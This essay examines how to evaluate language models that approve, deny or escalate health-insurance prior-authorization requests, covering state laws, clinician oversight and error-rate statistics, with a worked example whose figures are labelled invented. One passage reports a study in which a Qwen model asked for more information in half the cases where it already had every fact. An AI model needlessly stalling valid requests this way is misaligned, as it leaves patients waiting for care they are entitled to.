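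Researchers studying denials need cases in which someone independent judged the refusal. New York and California publish thousands of these from their outside reviews of insurers' denials. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) uses them to build a prediction test, and also provides 8,311 laws, coverage rules, guidelines and case reports for other researchers to use. In the test, a model reads a short description of a denied request and must predict whether the outside reviewer will overturn or uphold the denial, or decide that the description is too vague to tell.

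The published case summaries usually reveal the result, so Gartner marked by hand the parts of 1,000 summaries that a patient could have known before appealing. A small model trained on those examples then extracted similar passages from the other summaries. The test set has 9,745 cases. Reviewers overturned the denial in 4,393 and upheld it in 5,177, and the remaining 175 were too vague.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted 53.2% of the cases correctly after seeing two examples. Always answering "upheld" would have scored 53.1%. Much smaller models that Gartner trained on past cases got 71% to 74% right. GPT-4o mini did poorly, but the test is weak evidence of how a current model would do as a reviewer, because the case descriptions are only a sentence or two long and a real reviewer reads the medical records.

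Gartner reports only averages across the three answers, so the direction of the errors is again unknown. The direction matters because a patient might use the tool to decide whether to appeal. If the model wrongly predicts "upheld," the patient may give up on care the insurer should have covered, while a wrong "overturned" wastes only the time spent on a failed appeal. Gartner advises people who urgently need coverage to ignore the predictions and consult an expert.

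The task also differs from judging whether a denial was false, because the model learns what reviewers usually do, including their mistakes and biases. Its training data include only denials that patients contested through to an outside review. Gartner warns that an insurer could misuse the trained models to review appeals semi-automatically. Such a system would reject appeals that resemble past unsuccessful ones, whether or not the patient's own file met the rules.

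### Telling a model that errors have unequal costs

An insurer or regulator might try to control the balance of a model's errors by telling it how bad each kind is. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this approach on a medical prediction rather than a coverage decision. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompt also stated how bad it was to miss a future patient relative to flagging a healthy woman, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20.

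By the threshold formula, a model told that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anyone with more than about a 5% risk. If told that a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, it should flag only those above about 95%. The model should therefore answer "high" more often as misses become worse relative to false alarms, and "low" more often as the reverse happens.

The researchers tried three wordings of the cost sentence on each model, for 12 combinations. Only the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, responded correctly in both directions, and only with the original wording. Several models shifted the same way whichever error the prompt described as costly, as if they were reacting to the size of the number. With one rephrasing, Qwen 2.5 32B became less likely to flag a woman when the cost of missing her rose.

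The models had the two pieces of information they needed but didn't combine them reliably. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to estimate each woman's risk about as well as standard statistical methods could, and to tell which error the prompt described as worse.

Each model also favored one kind of error over the other when the prompt didn't say how much each kind mattered. The 70B model flagged 93% of the women who later developed diabetes and 53% of those who didn't, and the smallest Qwen model flagged 98% and 72%. If flagging meant approving a request, both models would be lenient gatekeepers with few false denials. But nobody chose that balance of errors, and the same model could have a different balance on a coverage question.

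These models date from 2024 and answered without writing out their reasoning first. Current models are far more capable and may follow such instructions much better, but no one seems to have run the same test on a current model with coverage files. Until someone does, it is safer to have the model or another program estimate a probability and then apply the cost ratio outside the model, as Elkan recommended. Not every product allows this. Anterior's software gives a yes-or-no recommendation without a probability, so an insurer that wanted fewer false approvals couldn't just raise a threshold.

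### What the tests leave out

The table shows how much each test reveals about the two kinds of error.

| Test | Files | Standard for correct answers | False denials | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InsClaimBench* | Generated claims | Fixed formulas | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated cases | Human walkthroughs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Seo and colleagues | Cases written from a guideline | Specialists and a nurse | At most 2.7% | 2% to 5% |
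| Wu and colleagues | One invented cancer case | None | Can't be defined | Can't be defined |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | Real requests | Nurses | Not tested, but 6.5% needless escalations | 5.7% |
| Gartner | Summaries of real appeals | Outside reviewers | Not reported | Not reported |

Only Seo and colleagues' test yields a false denial rate. It covers 74 eligible cases in three cancers, each with its facts already sorted into a list. Even a model that got all 74 right could have an underlying false denial rate of about 4%. The inspector general's re-review found that Medicare Advantage insurers falsely denied roughly 7 in 1,000 requests, so the test is too small to show whether a model does better or worse than the insurers' existing reviewers.

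Real files are much messier than the ones in most of these tests. According to Selvaraj and colleagues, a patient's records often run to hundreds of pages, including scans and faxes, with the relevant facts scattered throughout. The inspector general's reviewers found insurers asking for documents that were already in the file. A test that presents the facts as a short list can't detect that mistake. Language models could help most with avoiding it, since they can read every page.

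Privacy rules make real medical files hard to share, but some other records are public. California publishes its decisions on food assistance appeals, which give the county's reason, the household's objection and the outcome, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). These cases would be a harder and more realistic test than invented ones, though they leave out households that never appealed.

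The tested models are also out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones, and GPT-4o, which showed the most striking racial gaps, is more than two years old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes overall, but they may not make fewer false denials. A model that is stricter about missing documents would approve fewer incomplete files, including those of patients who qualify.

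## How to evaluate a language-model gatekeeper when its errors have unequal costs

The published tests don't settle whether an insurer should let a model refuse requests, though lawmakers have partly settled it. Under a growing number of US rules, software may approve a request or pass it on, but only a clinician may refuse it on medical grounds. These rules imply that a false denial is worse than a false approval, without specifying how much worse.

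### Laws that let software approve but not refuse

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base medical decisions on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains that a program may predict how long a patient will need a nursing facility, but the insurer can't end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. That would rule out the practice alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, though Gene Lokken's coverage ended before the rule existed.

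If the patient appeals, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage is correct. But if the reviewer sides with whichever position is more likely, that burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. This standard implies a cost ratio of about 1, meaning it treats wrongly ending coverage as about as bad as wrongly continuing it.

Medicare weighs the two harms more explicitly when insurers write their own criteria, which they may do only where Medicare's are incomplete. An insurer must show publicly that the clinical benefits of its criteria are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care. Software may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time. Updating a language model could accidentally break that rule, because the new version may apply the same wording more strictly.

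CMS (2024) proposed further limits on insurers' AI that November, but the final rule for 2026 left them out.

California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The ban on modifying care covers partial approvals. Software may still approve a request by itself, so the law in effect requires a system that either approves a request or escalates it to a clinician.

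Four states passed similar laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Seven more followed in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE, a company that runs conferences for health insurers.

| State | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | Only clinicians deny on medical grounds, and insurers report yearly on denials that involved AI |
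| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for a denial or delay |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Decisions rest on the patient's own history, and insurers certify yearly that they monitor accuracy |
| Colorado | January 2027 | A clinician reviews medical denials, and insurers audit accuracy |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A licensed clinician reviews and approves each denial |
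| Utah | January 2027 | Reviewers use independent judgment, and insurers publish approval and denial figures |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A person reviews any decision to pay a claim as a cheaper service |

If a law only bars AI from being the "sole" basis for a denial, a clinician who agrees with the software after a glance might satisfy it. Arizona, by contrast, requires medical directors to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment, according to the American Medical Association.

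Most of these laws cover only refusals on medical grounds, a small minority of refused claims, so a model could still refuse the warehouse worker's MRI over a missing form. State laws also generally don't reach employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, and most people with job-based insurance are in such plans, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The accuracy requirements are weak too, because accuracy combines both kinds of error, so systems A and B would score the same.

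### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to evaluate those laws by March 11, 2026. By mid-2026, Commerce hadn't published its evaluation, and the Justice Department had taken no action beyond a lawsuit in Colorado, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

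An executive order can't override these state laws by itself, as the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* notes, but the threat of a lawsuit may still discourage legislators. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects such lawsuits to fail, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Legislators 'greatly disturbed' by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI*.

Congress could override state laws on insurers' use of AI. The White House has asked it to block "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protections alone, and KFF considers it an open question which group the insurance laws would fall into. A June House draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), but it might not have covered laws on how insurers use AI. A Senate draft would override state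 AI laws and give AI companies new duties, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law. Even a broad override might spare a separate part of California's statute, which reserves medical denials to licensed clinicians and doesn't mention software.

### Does a clinician's signature catch mistakes?

The state laws protect patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians notice such errors in coverage denials, but researchers have studied the question in other settings.

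In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%, so even the experts often followed bad advice.

A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found a more reassuring pattern at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard the caller's account, which they could compare with the score.

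An insurer's clinician who reads the whole record may notice a therapist's note that the software missed, but one who reads only the software's summary can't, because the note isn't in it. Mello and colleagues worry about "toothless" human review of this kind, and about insurers pressing reviewers to follow the software. Cigna's reviewers spent 1.2 seconds per claim, which left no time to read the record. Human involvement didn't prevent errors in Michigan either, where 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong.

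An insurer can measure its catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations to deny that its clinicians overturn, much as airport security tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An auditor could take old requests that independent experts have judged valid, attach a plausible recommendation to deny to each, and mix them into the clinicians' work. If clinicians overturn 40 of 100 such recommendations, the catch rate is 40%, give or take 10 points. Hiding the software's summary from a random half of the clinicians would show how much the summary contributes to the errors they miss.

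### When waiting becomes a refusal

SB 1120 forbids software to delay care, yet every escalation causes some delay. A California insurer has five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger. These periods start only when the insurer has the information it reasonably needs and has requested, so a model that keeps asking for documents can push back the deadline. To prevent this, the law allows the insurer to request only necessary information. If the insurer will miss the deadline, it must explain in writing what is missing and when to expect a decision. The regulator can fine it for each failure.

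A small shortage of clinicians can create a long queue. Say an insurer gets 1,000 requests a working day and its software escalates 28% of them, as Doctronic's did in Utah. If clinicians can review only 250 of the 280 escalated cases a day, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After about 42 working days, a new case waits five days before anyone opens it, and the wait keeps growing. Some patients will give up even though no one has denied their requests.

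Washington hospitals reported waits of four to eight weeks under Medicare's WISeR pilot. An evaluation should therefore record how long each request takes and count an approval as a false denial if it comes too late for the care to serve its purpose. The cutoff might be a few days for a hospital patient who needs rehabilitation and a couple of months for a routine scan.

### Writing the answer key

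Take a language model that an insurer is considering for scans like the warehouse worker's MRI. All the figures for this model are invented.

The evaluators first need a correct answer for every test case. They fix the text of the coverage rule, then ask two clinicians who don't work for the insurer to judge each request against it, with a third settling any disagreement. The clinicians don't see the model's answer or the insurer's original decision. They see only the documents the insurer had when it made that decision. Otherwise the model would be marked wrong for not using a note that arrived only on appeal.

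*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem temporal leakage. It also recommends testing a locked version of the model and giving it each case in a separate session, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. Running every file several times is also worthwhile, since the same input can produce different answers. If a model refuses a valid request in one run out of five, the patient faces a 20% risk of a false denial, which a majority vote over the runs would hide.

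The test needs the unclear and incomplete files that real gatekeepers get. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, because hand-picked examples tend to be too clear. In this example, the evaluators take 2,000 past requests in the order they arrived. The clinicians find that 1,500 met the rules, 200 didn't, and 300 lacked a document needed to decide. The evaluators then collect the missing documents and find that 240 of those 300 patients would have qualified. This second judgment lets them tell whether a qualified patient lost out because the model misread the file or because a document was missing.

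If each clinician spends 20 minutes on a request and costs $100 an hour, the labels cost about $133,000. That is a lot for a research project but not for a large insurer, which can reuse the files whenever it changes models. Evaluators can also test borderline behavior more cheaply by removing one document from a complete file and checking whether the model detects the omission.

### Four answers instead of two

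A model that can only approve or deny has to guess when a document is missing. A better test lets it approve, deny, ask for more information or escalate to a clinician. The model should ask when a document could settle the question and escalate when the question calls for judgment.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested how models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. They showed each model 50 invented patients, each with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the facts, for 200 cases in total. Three models, from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, all chose the same option in only 63 of the 200 cases. The Alibaba model, Qwen 3.8 27B, asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had every fact.

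Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same cases with just two options, to diagnose or abstain.

| Qwen's result in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. For a gatekeeper, a similar result would leave many more valid requests waiting in a queue for almost no gain in safety. Qwen also wasn't clearly good at choosing what to ask. It diagnosed 44% of patients correctly after getting the fact it requested and 38% after getting a random fact, a difference that could easily be chance. These were diagnoses rather than coverage decisions, and no expert had judged which option was right for each case. An answer key for coverage requests can include that judgment.

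The insurer's hypothetical model gives these answers:

| Clinicians' judgment | Approve | Ask for more | Escalate | Deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the rules | 1,290 | 60 | 135 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Document missing | 60 | 180 | 45 | 15 | 300 |
| Did not meet the rules | 16 | 14 | 60 | 110 | 200 |

### Error rates, groups and sample size

The model denied 15 of the 1,500 requests that met the rules, a false denial rate of 1%. It denied 140 requests in all, so 11% of its denials were false. It approved 16 of the 200 requests that didn't meet the rules, a false approval rate of 8%. The 15 denials of incomplete files belong on a separate line as procedural denials. If these patients are typical of those with incomplete files, about 12 would have qualified.

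An overall false denial rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 patients with valid requests go to rural clinics that send their notes by fax, and these patients receive eight of the 15 false denials. Their false denial rate is 2.7%, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would appear in about 4 tests in 1,000. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing the groups before the test, and suggest age, sex, race and ethnicity.

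Detecting smaller gaps takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false denial rates of 2% and 4%, evaluators need about 1,140 valid requests from each group. An easier check is to change only the patient's race, age or address in a file and see whether the answer changes. This would catch direct bias but miss a problem with faxes.

Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If a model makes no false denials on *n* valid requests, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. With 300 valid requests the limit is 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% would still make no false denials in 300 requests about 5% of the time. One false denial in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To show that a model's rate is probably below the 7 in 1,000 implied by the inspector general's re-review, evaluators need about 430 valid requests without an error. To show a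 rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000.

The false-denial rate is calculated only from requests that met the rules, and running 300 files five times still gives only 300 distinct cases. If a hypothetical model wrongly denies 15 of 1,500 distinct qualifying requests, the 95% confidence interval for its false-denial rate is roughly 0.6% to 1.6%.

### Pricing three ways to use the model

The insurer could let the model deny requests alone, have clinicians quickly sign its denials, or have them review those requests without seeing its recommendation. To compare these options, the evaluators have to follow each request to its final outcome.

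Under all three, six of the 60 doctors' offices that the model asked for unnecessary documents never reply. Clinicians also wrongly refuse four of the 135 valid requests that the model escalated, and wrongly approve six of the 60 invalid ones. So ten people who qualified lose their scans even though the model didn't deny their requests.

Of the model's 125 denials, 15 are false and 110 are correct. In a quick sign-off, clinicians overturn six of the false denials and, by mistake, two of the correct ones. In a fresh review, they overturn 12 false denials and eight correct ones. The fresh reviews cost $40 each, or $5,000 in total, as much as five unneeded $1,000 scans. The table counts a false approval as one unit of cost and leaves out the incomplete files.

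| | Model denies alone | Quick sign-off | Fresh review | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | 25 | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| False approvals | 22 | 24 | 30 | 200 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1 | 47 | 43 | 48 | 200 |
| Ratio of 2 | 72 | 62 | 61 | 200 |
| Ratio of 5 | 147 | 119 | 100 | 200 |
| Ratio of 10 | 272 | 214 | 165 | 200 |
| Ratio of 20 | 522 | 404 | 295 | 200 |

Letting the model deny requests alone does more harm than a quick sign-off if a false denial is more than one third as bad as a false approval. Fresh review becomes the better choice when a false denial is about 1.8 times as bad, and approving everything is best above about 12.7 times. If an unnecessary delay is one fiftieth as bad as a false denial, the 195 valid requests that the model escalated or questioned add the equivalent of about four false denials, which lowers the threshold for approving everything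 to about 10.

These results depend heavily on the catch rates, so the insurer should measure them before it debates ratios. If clinicians caught 80% of false denials in the quick sign-off, as in the fresh review, the insurer would have no reason to pay for the slower process.

### Checking decisions after launch

A test on old files can't show how the model will behave once doctors adapt to it, or how a later version will behave, so independent clinicians should regularly re-review random samples of real denials, appealed or not, and of real approvals. In the calculation for Medicare Advantage, a sample of about 270 denials gives a margin of error of four percentage points.

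Suppose the insurer decides 99,000 requests in a year, and another 1,000 lapse because a doctor's office never answered a question. Reviewers find that 13% of the 5,000 denials and 2% of the 94,000 approvals were false. That makes 650 false denials and 1,880 false approvals, for a false denial rate of 0.7%. They then contact a random sample of the patients whose requests lapsed and find that 60% would have qualified. This means another 600 people went without a scan they were entitled to, which nearly doubles the rate to 1.3%. An insurer that samples only its formal denials would miss almost half of the patients wrongly left without a scan.

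When a vendor updates the model, the insurer should rerun the original 2,000 files and look at the cases where the answers changed. Suppose the new version denies 12 valid requests that the old one approved, and approves three that the old one denied. If the two versions were equally strict, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time. The false-denial rate would have risen from 1% to 1.6%, which looks like noise unless the evaluators compare the same files.

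### Can the patient act on the reason?

A denial does less harm if the letter tells the patient how to fix the problem. A letter can still mislead even if it meets all of SB 1120's requirements, which are a clear explanation, the criteria used, the clinical reasons and, for the doctor, the name and direct phone number of the person responsible.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from federal public housing rules. A family has savings above the limit and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough to exclude it. A language model's explanation cites only the savings. The explanation is true, but if the family spends down its savings and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

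Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid, into exact programs and had 20 models explain denials under them. Arunkumar then tested whether changing the facts cited in each explanation could reverse the decision. When a denial had several reasons, the strongest models cited enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest models in 23% to 70%. For denials with four or more reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%.

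That measure is generous because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would work. When models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly as written led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The cases are also invented combinations of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants have several problems at once.

The usual way to check explanations would miss this failure. When Arunkumar asked other language models whether the reasons in the explanations were correct, they approved nearly all of them. One of these graders, GPT-6 Luna, was very good at spotting useless explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. Asking a model to list every rule that caused the denial helped the weaker models a great deal. Giving the model the complete list of reasons worked better still, but a language model that makes the coverage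 decision itself has no such list.

To test its denial letters, the insurer can have evaluators make exactly the change each letter asks for and resubmit the file. In the running example, they add the requested documents to the 12 incomplete files whose patients qualified. If the model approves nine and denies three over a second document that the letter didn't list, a quarter of the letters failed the test.

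A false denial needs a different check because the patient has nothing to fix. The letter should name the criterion the model marked as unmet and list the records it processed, so the doctor can point to the page it missed.

### Disputed labels, disputed costs and abuse

Expert reviewers disagree, so their labels are not a definitive answer key, and labeling errors distort the two error rates very differently. If a perfect model judges 1,000 requests, 900 of which meet the rules, and reviewers mislabel 3% of each group, they will mark 27 valid requests as invalid and three invalid ones as valid. The model's false denial rate will appear to be 0.3%, which is nearly right. But its false approval rate will appear to be 22%, because it approved 27 of the 124 requests that reviewers marked as invalid.

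An insurer could use an error rate based on disputed labels to argue that a good model is too lenient. Evaluators should give a second group of reviewers every case in which the model and the label disagree, along with some in which they agree. They should also report results both for all cases and for only those on which the first two reviewers agreed. If one model does better in both sets of results, the disputes don't affect the choice of model. Where clinicians often disagree about a criterion, the insurer should rewrite it before automating it.

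People will also disagree about the cost ratio. The rough range for disability payments, 0.8 to 4.2, includes the point where fresh review becomes less costly than a quick sign-off. But people can still agree that the model shouldn't deny requests alone, because that is not the lowest-cost option in the table at any ratio above one third.

The worry about abuse is more serious. Once doctors' offices learn which phrases lead to approval, they can put them in every request, and software can write the requests for them. The 8% false approval rate comes from old files that weren't written with this model in mind. If unqualified requests doubled to 400 and the model approved half of the new ones, it would approve 116 unqualified requests on its own instead of 16.

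Re-reviewing a sample of approvals is the best defense against abuse, because it doesn't make honest patients wait. In the original test, about 1% of the model's approvals on complete files were false, so a re-review of 300 would find about four. After the change, it would find about 25. The insurer could then audit the offices responsible and leave the threshold alone for everyone else. Before launch, it could pay a few doctors' offices to try to get invalid requests through. For very expensive or dangerous treatments, where catching abuse afterwards is too late, a person should also check approvals before they take effect.

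### Who should be responsible for testing

Mello and colleagues at Stanford want insurers to vet AI tools before adopting them and monitor them afterwards, with the most scrutiny for tools that could wrongly suggest that a request doesn't qualify. That is the right priority when false denials are the worse error. They also want insurers to look beyond speed and denial rates, and regulators to require disclosure of the tools and their results. But they don't set an error rate or a sample size, so an insurer could satisfy most of the proposals without measuring how often its tools are wrong. The proposals would be much stronger if they required insurers to estimate a false denial rate by re-reviewing a random sample of decisions.

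Their most specific proposal is that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a clinician assesses the complex ones without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny. The mammogram study supports hiding the recommendation. The case for banning summaries is weaker, since software could find documents that human reviewers overlook. I would let the software list the evidence for coverage, with page numbers, and test whether clinicians then catch more false denials.

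Mello and colleagues also recommend training staff to recognize AI errors. Training is cheap, but the most experienced radiologists still followed wrong suggestions about half the time, so training can't replace measurement. One large insurer already has 1,000 uses for AI, and Mello and colleagues think real oversight of that many is unrealistic. But most of those uses presumably don't decide anyone's coverage, and only the ones that do need the full procedure.

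*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's proposal to move the duty from insurers to software vendors. States would regulate coverage algorithms as products, much as the FDA regulates risky medical devices. Vendors would have to validate their software before selling it and monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue. Specialized state offices with data scientists would run the system instead of insurance commissioners.

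The main attraction of regulating the products that health plans buy is that states can do so even for employers' self-funded plans, which federal law shields from most state regulation. Oliva concedes that courts might not accept this distinction between plans and products. Even then, the rules could cover other plans, including ordinary insurance policies and Medicaid managed care.

Each insurer would still have to test the software with its own rules and its own patients' files, because a vendor's results with one insurer's criteria may not hold for another's. In the Korean cancer-drug test, just reformatting the guideline made every model less accurate.
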